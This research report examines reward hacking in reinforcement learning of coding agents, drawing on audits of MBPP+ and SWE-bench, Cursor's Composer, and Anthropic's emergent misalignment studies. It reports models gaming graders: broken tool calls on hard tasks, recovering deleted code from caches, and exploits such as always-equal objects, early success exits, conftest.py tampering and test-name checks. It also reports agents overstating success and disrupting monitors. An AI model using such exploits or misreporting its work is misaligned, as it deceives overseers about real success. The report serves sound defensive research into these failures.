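### An audit that predicts where wrong code earns reward

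Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and these were graded on both the original and the extra tests. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%. If no program passes the original tests, leakiness is undefined. Measuring leakiness for 250 exercises takes 4,000 short programs and no training.

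For each exercise, Chuyifei Zhang measured what share of the programs rewarded during training on the weak tests were false positives, meaning that they failed the extra tests. The ranking of exercises by this share closely matched the ranking by leakiness, with a correlation of 0.80 across 216 exercises (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 exercises that the audit had marked as leaky and 2.1% on the rest. Zhang had preregistered these analyses.

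The high correlation is less surprising given that both measurements used the same two sets of tests and training had changed the model only a little. The audit shows where tests miss the untrained model's errors, but it doesn't show which exploits a policy may discover later.

Sixteen attempts are also too few for hard exercises. On one of them, the untrained DeepSeek model passed the original tests only four times, each time with a program that also passed the extra tests. Four clean passes are consistent with a true leakiness of up to 60%, and in training, more than half of the rewarded programs for that exercise were false positives. Training later produced false positives on 74 exercises that the audit had rated clean, so the audit is worth repeating with training traces.

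The bigger obstacle is that most agent tasks have no counterpart to MBPP+, so a developer would first have to write stronger tests or have experts mark the passing attempts. This work may be manageable if errors are as concentrated as they were here, where the 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of all false positives.

### More reward, but almost the same ability

The models trained on weak tests earned reward on about 59% of their attempts, compared with about 50% for those trained on strong tests, a difference of 8.37 points. But only 50% of the weak-test models' attempts passed both sets of tests, so nearly all of their additional reward came from false positives.

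On the held-out tasks, the strong-test models scored 0.20 points higher than the weak-test models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound for the gap was 0.75 points, half the preregistered limit. The upper bound was also below the limit for the other two model families, although for Llama it exceeded the limit on the MBPP exercises alone.

These numbers are less reassuring when compared with the total gain from training. Both sets of Qwen models improved by less than three points on held-out MBPP exercises and less than two on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and a loss of 1.5 points about three quarters. So although the experiment rules out a large drop in ability, weak tests may still make training considerably less effective.

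The experiment also had no control runs with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If part of the two-point gain here would have appeared with any reward, training on either set of tests would give similar results regardless of the tests' quality.

An average over all held-out tasks could also hide damage on some of them. On the 47 held-out MBPP exercises with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on strong tests finished 1.6 points ahead of those trained on weak tests, with almost no gap on the other 81. This finding is exploratory and fragile. Five exercises account for 60% of the gap, and without them the interval includes zero. Chuyifei Zhang also tried 106 ways of dividing the exercises into leaky and clean. After correcting for the choice among these divisions,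 the probability of such a result by chance was between 9% and 39%, depending on the method. The DeepSeek models had a gap of 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

### How many false positives were real bugs

A program that passes three tests and fails one of a hundred others may still be correct, because some of the extra tests are faulty. In a first check of 24 false positives, eight verdicts depended on such faults. In a second check, six of 20 supposed bugs were not bugs. Chuyifei Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs, using written rules that a person had approved for each exercise.

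One exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. EvalPlus generated the expected answers with a buggy reference solution, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected answer. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. Another exercise requires whole numbers as input, but three of its extra tests use decimals such as 1000000.0, which make correct programs crash.

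After these exclusions, 1,342 false positives, or 48%, contained real bugs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on a few exercises. The estimate fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as the rules excluded more faulty tests, and another round of exclusions might lower it further.

| Measurement | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and rewarded false positives | Preregistered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
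| Additional share of false positives on leaky exercises | Preregistered | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were real bugs | Exploratory | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Strong-test lead on leaky held-out exercises | Exploratory | +1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

The Llama figure of 63% was checked the least and includes code with syntax errors, so it doesn't show that weak tests affected Llama most. For DeepSeek, the plan made a share of at least 10% one condition for a successful replication.

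If only real bugs count, the weak tests wrongly rewarded about 4% of the Qwen models' attempts, less than half the raw rate. The strong tests must also have withheld reward from some correct programs. This could have hurt the models trained on the strong tests, while scoring the held-out tasks with similar tests could have helped them. The small gap therefore compares a weak grader with a stricter but imperfect one, and doesn't estimate how much a perfect grader would add.

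### Did training select old errors or teach new ones?

Wrong programs can earn reward throughout training for two reasons. The model may keep making mistakes it was already making, some of which pass the tests. Or it may learn to exploit the tests, in which case false positives should become more common or take new forms. The evidence here is mostly exploratory, but it favours the first explanation.

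False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training on weak tests and 15.2% in the last. The share was also flat for Llama but fell for DeepSeek. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, the wrong programs were all different, so the models had not converged on one trick. A search of the false positives from all three model families found no signs of deliberate hacking.

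Chuyifei Zhang also compared the trained models' errors with those of the untrained models. On 11 exercises, the trained models kept producing a characteristic wrong output. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives, although the count ranges from seven to ten depending on how the models are combined. This is weaker evidence about real bugs than the count of nine suggests, because on four of those exercises the audit had attributed most of the failures to the extra tests or to slow but correct programs.

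GRPO may explain why the share of passing programs that are wrong stayed flat. Suppose 20% of the programs that pass an exercise are wrong. Within a group, right and wrong passing programs get the same advantage, so training makes both more likely and doesn't directly change their ratio. A true exploit passes more often than honest work, as in the experiments with planted trigger words, so training can increase its share.

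The balance breaks down when every passing program in a group is wrong, because training then reinforces only wrong programs. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one pass, and in 13.7% and 13.9% of such groups for the other two families. On exercises where every passing program in the audit had been a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed rewards contained a correct solution.

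The pressure towards wrong programs was therefore real, but it might have needed more time to have an effect. To test this, Chuyifei Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs for DeepSeek and Llama. The share of groups in which every passing program was wrong did not grow. The DeepSeek runs would probably have detected a rise of about 3.5 points over the 800 steps, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of four points nearly two thirds of the time.

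### How far the result reassures

Each exercise calls for a single short function, and all the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Judging by the number of attempts, each exercise came up only about three times in a model's 400 training steps. An agent working in a full code repository has far more opportunities to find a shortcut. Evidence from repository tasks is also limited, though the tests that Zhang and colleagues added to SWE-Gym similarly lowered training reward without a detectable change in held-out scores.

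The kind of error also matters. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes between false positives that arise passively, because the tests have poor coverage, and those that an agent obtains by exploiting leaked information, such as a fix it finds online. The MBPP errors are passive. A mistake in counting capital letters may earn reward on one exercise, but it doesn't help on the next, so training has no general habit to strengthen.

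Even a very small model training on simple exercises can come to rely on a general exploit when one is available. In the experiment by Zimmer and colleagues, the half-billion-parameter model that learned to copy tests from its prompt trained partly on MBPP. It also trained for much longer, with 15 passes through its problems, or roughly 7,500 updates.

Gupta and Joshi classify the MBPP result under errors that the policy cannot exploit. They also warn that an audit before training may understate the exploitable errors that a policy later produces. In one study they cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from the strongest.

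An exploratory follow-up to the MBPP experiment supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, read programs without running them and estimated whether each was correct. In a random pair of one correct program and one false positive, it rated the correct one higher 89% of the time when small models had written the false positives, but only 62% of the time when it had written the programs itself. This suggests that reading the code is a poor substitute for stronger tests once the policy is a strong model. It doesn't show that the model favours its own work, because the two sets of programs differ.

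DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more capable model, but 15% of its programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, about the same share as for the untrained Qwen model. The two models' failures also tended to be on the same exercises. Some of these failures will again be the fault of the extra tests, but an audit with a small model may still help find weak tests for a larger one.

Other studies have found that better tests do improve training. In *CodeContests+* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming competition problems scored higher on a separate benchmark when the training used improved tests instead of the old ones. Its score rose from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. But the old tests had rejected at least 90% of correct solutions on more than 4,000 problems, so part of the gain could come from removing false negatives.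 *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports more sustained gains on medium and hard problems with better tests. Its training problems were screened separately with each set of tests, so the two training sets may also have contained different problems.

A large test set can still miss many bugs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the roughly 100 tests per problem in CodeContests+ were often too similar, and that about 200 more varied tests accepted far fewer wrong programs. A leakiness audit that used the CodeContests+ tests would have rated some exercises as clean only because the audit's tests missed the same bugs as the exercises' own tests.

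## Cheating learned in production training at Cursor and Anthropic

The wrong programs in the MBPP experiment were mostly mistakes that the small models already made, and training did little to make them more common. In production training, a much stronger model makes many more attempts, has tools, and is rewarded by a complicated system. Cursor and Anthropic have both described models that learned to cheat under such conditions. The flaws in Cursor's training were accidental, while Anthropic's researchers left exploits open on purpose to study what else changes in a model that learns to cheat.

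### How Cursor turns users' responses into rewards

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a method from March 2026 that trains on real users instead. Each cycle has four steps:

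1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of benchmarks, including the company's own CursorBench, and goes out to users if it shows no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions a day. Speed matters because the training method works best on attempts by the current version of the model. Training on traces from earlier versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

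In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and doesn't explain how much these measures overlap with the training rewards. If they overlap a lot, the test has some of the weakness of a holdout scored by the training grader.

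### When discarding a trace acts as a reward

Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to emit a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded traces carried no penalty.

The update rule shows why this works. Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives it for Tab, the company's autocomplete model:

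∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

Here J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The reward multiplies each attempt's contribution to the weight update, so an attempt with a reward of 0 adds nothing. Discarding an attempt's trace therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

In a made-up example where success earns +1 and failure −1, an honest attempt with success probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

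| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, trace discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |

When an honest attempt has less than a 50% chance of success, a broken call earns a higher reward on average, even though that reward is never positive. On hard tasks, training therefore makes honest attempts less likely and the model's other possible outputs more likely.

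The filter can also make the measured success rate rise while the model solves fewer tasks. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. In 100 honest attempts, it solves 55 tasks. If it learns to break its tool calls on the harder half, it solves only 40. But the filter removes the 50 broken traces from the training data, and 40 of the remaining 50 succeed, so the success rate that the developer sees rises from 55% to 80%.

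GRPO would be less exposed to this problem. If the developer drops the broken traces before computing the group's mean, the remaining advantages average zero, so training has no overall push away from honest attempts. But GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same task, and a user normally makes a request only once.

Cursor fixed this by keeping traces with broken tool calls and treating them as negative examples. Any honest attempt with some chance of success is now the better choice, as the table's last column shows.

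Length limits can create a similar loophole. Some teams exclude attempts from training if they exceed the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which this made outputs grow too quickly. The payoff table suggests why, since an attempt that runs past the limit can no longer count as a failure. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the same filter made short and medium-length answers more accurate. Cursor saw no benefit from the filter in small trials and kept the overlong attempts in training.

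Before training, a developer could have found the broken-call flaw without using a model by listing every rule that removes a trace and checking whether the agent could trigger it. The developer could then have tested this by adding a broken tool call to a failed attempt and seeing whether the attempt escaped its penalty. Reading recorded traces would probably have been less useful, because the broken calls in them would have been accidental.

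### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalise every question. But the reward function never stopped favouring questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the model's behaviour.

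A reward of 0 for doing nothing can also work as intended. In a simplified example for Tab, Shomil Jain gives an accepted suggestion +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the user would accept with probability p, a suggestion earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but training with it produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the suggestions the model stopped making were mostly ones users would have rejected.

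Users lose very little when an autocomplete tool makes no suggestion. But an agent that answers a clear request with a question hasn't done the work, so a neutral reward is too high.

Checks before training could have caught part of this problem. A payoff table would have shown that needless questions carried no penalty, and a set of unambiguous requests would have tested whether the grader scores a competent edit above a question. Neither check would have predicted how far the editing rate would fall. Detecting that drop requires monitoring during training, with an alarm on simple measures such as the share of responses that contain an edit.

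### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on a live product gives the model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts that score. With real users, if the reward captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted exploit amounts to a bug report.

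The argument depends on that "if". Users can expose a bad outcome only if their displeasure affects the reward, and that condition failed in both of Cursor's own cases. A user who ran into a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the filter threw the response away. The reward kept favouring the clarifying questions until Cursor's staff saw the editing rate drop.

Users also judge only what they notice. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw like the overly broad cookie in the R2E-Gym traces could go unnoticed for far longer. An agent can also win approval by misreporting its work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of real coding sessions by the research lab Transluce. The study found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening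 monitoring or review, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

Cursor is right that users provide evidence that a simulated grader lacks, and a five-hour cycle lets the company fix a flaw quickly. But the same cycle delivers a new exploit to customers within hours, so user feedback works better as an addition to checks before training than as a replacement for them.

### Answers left behind in synthetic tasks

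Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project without breaking the rest. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the project's tests provide the reward.

The model could recover some of the deleted material. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out the cache's format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found these exploits with AI monitoring tools during training.

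*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, reports simpler versions of the problem. Its model read fixes from the code's version history, as in *Arctic-SWE*, and copied a finished implementation out of a build directory. The developers removed the revealing history, build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source folders. They also restored protected test files so that an agent's changes to them couldn't affect the score.

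Developers can do most of this before training by searching each environment for the deleted code and the names in it. A plain text search may miss compiled files, so a better check is to give an attacking agent the explicit goal of recovering the answer. Even that could have missed some of Composer's exploits, because the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model improved.

The finished model also looked up answers during benchmarks. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain tested it for Cursor on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to the code's history and the open internet. Without that access, its score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. In one trace, the model found the commit (a recorded change) that fixed the bug and applied it directly. The drop doesn't prove that the synthetic tasks taught the model to look up answers.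 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also lost 14.1 points at its highest effort setting, and some of the removed access may have had honest uses.

### Anthropic's experiment: what else changes in a model that cheats

In the cases so far, a flawed grader has produced a model that does its task badly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether it can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

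*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiment and reproduces it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's researchers either told a model about certain exploits in its prompt or trained it on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training, where the exploits worked, and tested the model in situations unrelated to passing coding tests.

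The reproduction used three exploits:

- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- The program exits early with the code that signals success, before the tests can fail.
- The model adds a file called `conftest.py`, which configures the test software and can change how it reports results.

In Anthropic's experiment, the models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other ways. Rogero describes a drastic increase in deception, sabotage of safety research and disruption of monitoring. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the models only with chat questions could have concluded that they were safe.

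Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so cheating no longer means defying instructions. This limits the spread of misbehaviour but doesn't fix the flawed grader. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why it works and that later research has found gaps in its protection.

### How well the result holds up in open models

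Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes each of the open-weight models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS on competitive programming problems, using a variant of GRPO. In one setting, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In another, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, and the prompt didn't mention the exploits.

All four models learned to cheat in most of the runs with exploits in the prompt. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then measured misbehaviour with six tests. The table shows the average for several of the runs in which models cheated, and the two tests that contributed most to it.

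| Source of knowledge | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Prompt | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
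| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Misbehaviour spread, but unevenly. The highest average score comes almost entirely from one test, and the same model scored only 4% on another. The team also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the exploits disabled. After learning from documents, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In a third setting, which accidentally combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

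The reproduction also gave little support to inoculation prompting. Olmo 7B learned to cheat under all six prompts the team tried, and it learned fastest under those that encouraged cheating. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came with inoculation prompts. The team ran each prompt only once, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's result, but it is a reason not to rely on inoculation prompting alone.

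When the team added a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, Olmo still cheated about as often, but more of its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This matters for developers who look for cheating in a model's written reasoning. The finding comes from a few runs, and the team doesn't claim that the penalty caused the change.

### The objection that the models already knew the exploits

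In both experiments, the researchers told the models about the exploits before reinforcement learning began. Critics can object that the researchers supplied the cheating, and that the documents may also have taught the model to associate cheating with being a bad character.

Anthropic's main reply is that the documents alone didn't increase misbehaviour in its model, so the increase must have come from learning to cheat. This doesn't fully hold for open models. Golechha and colleagues found that documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, significantly raised misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B but made no significant difference to the two smaller models. For the larger models, comparing scores before and after the whole process would therefore exaggerate the effect of cheating. Comparing with a model trained with the exploits disabled is fairer, because both models have read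 the same documents.

Models can also know about an exploit without using it. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on documents mentioned the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Without hints, however, the document-trained models almost never used the exploits until reinforcement learning rewarded doing so. Training on these documents is fairly realistic, since articles about reward hacking are easy to find online and may already be in new models' training data.

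Whether a developer sees cheating spread to other misbehavior also depends on the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on examples of cheating and scored 0% on the paper's main misalignment test. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they also tested for deception, and found more activity in an internal feature linked to toxic personas.

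A check before training would easily have found Anthropic's exploits. Someone who knows them can write one cheating solution for each and see whether the grader accepts it. This check can't find the wider misbehaviour, which doesn't exist until the model has learned to cheat. To find that, developers need to test checkpoints during training, using both questions and tasks in which the model acts.

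### Why some models learn to cheat and others don't

Open experiments with a test-overwriting loophole show that models can also learn to cheat without prior instruction. The grader calls a function that runs the tests, and a flaw lets the model's program replace that function with one that always passes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this loophole and one other on LeetCode programming problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 in 325 runs, using about 9,000 GPU hours.

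They recorded the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts were cheats. A model that cheated more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner, and one that rarely cheated at first could learn the exploit and quickly start using it more often. The step varied even between repeated runs with the same settings. Models reached it earlier when they made more attempts at each problem.

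A tester can easily find the overwriting flaw before training by submitting a wrong program that redefines the test function and checking whether it passes.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat was much harder. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the solution works. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model could work out the flaw. In one task, the submitted code can change the inputs that the grader later uses to compute the expected answers.

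During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weaker tests missed, the same kind of passive error as in MBPP.

EleutherAI then trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to find exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

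These differences can't be used to rank model families as safe or unsafe, because the same family behaved differently across experiments. Qwen3 resisted cheating in EleutherAI's experiments but learned it in Deng and colleagues' experiments. GPT-OSS cheated readily after EleutherAI's training but didn't learn to cheat from documents alone at the AI Security Institute. One likely reason for the differing results is that the overwriting trick works on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's 26 types require different tricks.

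A developer therefore can't rely on a model's clean record in someone else's environment. A secure second grader like EleutherAI's gives more direct evidence, because it shows when the reward stops matching real success. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game, true success stopped rising in two models at about the time they began to cheat, and fell in two others. If a secure grader is too slow or expensive to provide the training reward, the developer can run it on a sample of attempts throughout training.

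## SWE-bench Verified: attacking the tests before training

Developers can look for exploits before training by having another model try to pass each task's tests with a wrong solution. In the audit that also covered the SWE-smith traces, Rajan ran this attack on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The weaker of two attackers found exploits on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger on 57.8%.

According to OpenAI, three software engineers had already independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 made it into the benchmark. But the review was designed mainly to find unclear issues and tests that reject correct fixes, not tests that accept wrong fixes.

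### How the attack works

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset, which come from the astronomy library Astropy and the web framework Django, and dropped one whose reference fix failed in the test setup. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacking model receives the issue, the tests that a fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it must not submit.
2. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue, and rates its confidence in each.
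3. Patches with a rating of at least 7 out of 10 go through the benchmark's normal grading.
4. Rajan compares each passing patch with the reference fix, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs, as in the audit of training traces.

The weaker attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed the tests with 25 of 127 patches, on 14 tasks. Some of the exploits are blatant. One Astropy patch checks which functions are running and makes the required change only if it finds the names of the two tests. In a Django task, a web response must return the binary data it receives in a `memoryview` object, but the exploit always returns the word "memoryview", which satisfies the test.

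### When the attacker submits the right answer

On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only with what was essentially the reference fix. Two of these fixes were identical to the reference, and the third differed only in using `return None` instead of `return`. Without comparing the fixes to the reference, the audit would have counted 14 exploitable tasks (28.6%) instead of 11 (22.4%).

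The mistake is much more common when the attacker hasn't seen any of the reference fix it has to avoid. Rajan also ran the stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, under this condition. Across three runs, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference, compared with 6 of 141 when it had seen the excerpt. It labelled one of its supposed exploits a "minimal true fix".

If a fix is only a line or two long, the shortest patch that passes may be the fix itself. The attacker may also remember the fix. The weaker attacker passed three tasks, all from Django, only by submitting the reference fix, and for one of them OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to reproduce that fix from a short piece of the issue. Rajan's results can't separate the two explanations, but either way a passing patch can't be counted as an exploit until someone has compared it with a correct solution.

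A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong, either. In one Django task, the issue asks for an empty result when the user passes an empty list of fields. The attacker's patch does this only for an empty list, while the reference fix does it for any empty collection. Rajan read all the weaker attacker's passing patches and classified this one as borderline. Counting only tasks with a patch that was clearly an exploit lowers the rate from 22.4% to 16.3%.

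### One set of tests, several rates

The audit's strictest count includes only tasks where the patch and the reference fix behave differently on an input that the issue describes. The table gives the range over three runs for the stronger attacker, with the average as a percentage.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
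| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 31–33 | 28–29 (57.8%) | 9–12 (21.8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 22–28 | 14–18 (32.0%) | 3–7 (10.2%) |

The tests are the same in every row, so the exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on the number of attempts. Each run with the excerpt found 28 or 29 exploitable tasks, but the three runs together found 35, or 71%. Developers who report an exploit rate should state which attacker they used, what it could see and how many attempts it made.

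None of these rates predicts how often a policy would cheat. The attacker sees the tests and is told to exploit them, while a coding agent in training usually can't see them and has no such instruction. But the policy may get many more attempts, and it is rewarded when one works. The attack behind the 32.0% figure is closer to the policy's situation because it leaves out the reference fix, but the attacker could still read the tests.

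The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and nobody has read the stronger attacker's 179 patches that differ from the reference. Therefore, 21.8% is a safer estimate than 57.8% for the share of tasks that reward a clearly wrong patch from that attacker. Rajan's three attacker runs cost about $10 in model use and the comparisons another $4, so a developer can afford to repeat the attack with each new model.

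### Attacks on newer benchmarks

Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four benchmarks from 2026. In one setting the model saw only what an agent would see, and in the other it also saw the tests. It usually had one attempt per task in each setting. A patch counted as an exploit only if it failed an additional test or a repaired grader that the reference solution passed. This standard is stricter than the one used for SWE-bench Verified, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

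| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Exploitable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

The result for SWE-bench Pro V2 is surprising because engineers had just repaired the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing it and how the project repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Yet one of Rajan's exploits is a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. Another adds a security option meant to reject untrusted arguments, but the option rejects only the two that the tests try. A further 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify as right or wrong.

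The engineers' methods partly explain this. They identified 34 tasks whose tests checked too little, discarded 33 of them and added a single check to the other. One of the final audits compared instructions, tests and reference fixes without running any code, and the other examined only failed attempts. An earlier automated audit did look for reward hacking, but evidently missed many weak tests.

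Dan and colleagues also closed a loophole that Rajan's attack on SWE-bench Verified could not have found, because the attack only submits patches. The old grader ran in the same container the agent had used. A scripted agent could leave the code untouched, replace the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", and earn full reward. The new grader copies the agent's patch into a clean container before testing it.

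The science tasks resisted attack much better. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks, which the Terminal-Bench team built with domain experts. Rajan gave an agent an hour on each task to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It scored zero on all 61 tasks that finished. A fitted parameter or a reconstructed map is probably harder to fake than code that only has to work on a few test inputs. Still, zero successes in 61 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5% for this attacker. The one exploit in the table came from an attacker that had read the grader and could regenerate its hidden text from a fixed random seed.

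### What models submit when nobody asks them to cheat

An attack shows whether a wrong solution can pass a task's tests. To find out how often this happens in ordinary attempts, Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the top models on DeepSWE, a benchmark with original tasks and hand-written tests. Of these, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. But two models agreed that only 47 were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the patches.

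In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a very different figure, judging 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE to be wrong. Their auditing agent writes a test for a requirement that a patch may violate, and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it. If the patch fails, a second agent judges whether the instructions require the tested behaviour.

The two studies examined different models and attempts, but Yao and colleagues' rate is close to the share of patches that Rajan found, before any review, to differ on a stated requirement. Much of the gap probably comes, then, from how strictly each study judged those differences. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound, and 43.5% depends heavily on how one model interpreted the instructions.

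Studies of SWE-bench Verified also differ in how many passing patches they reject. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stronger tests and rejected 19.8% of previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. Yao and colleagues rejected 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing attempts. Like attack rates, these figures are hard to interpret without knowing which model and method produced them.

### Why leaderboard scores don't validate an audit

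If weak tests help models pass, models should do better on the tasks that an audit flags. Rajan checked this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The stronger attacker had exploited 28 tasks in its first run, and the submissions passed these 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same human-rated difficulty. The gap was positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

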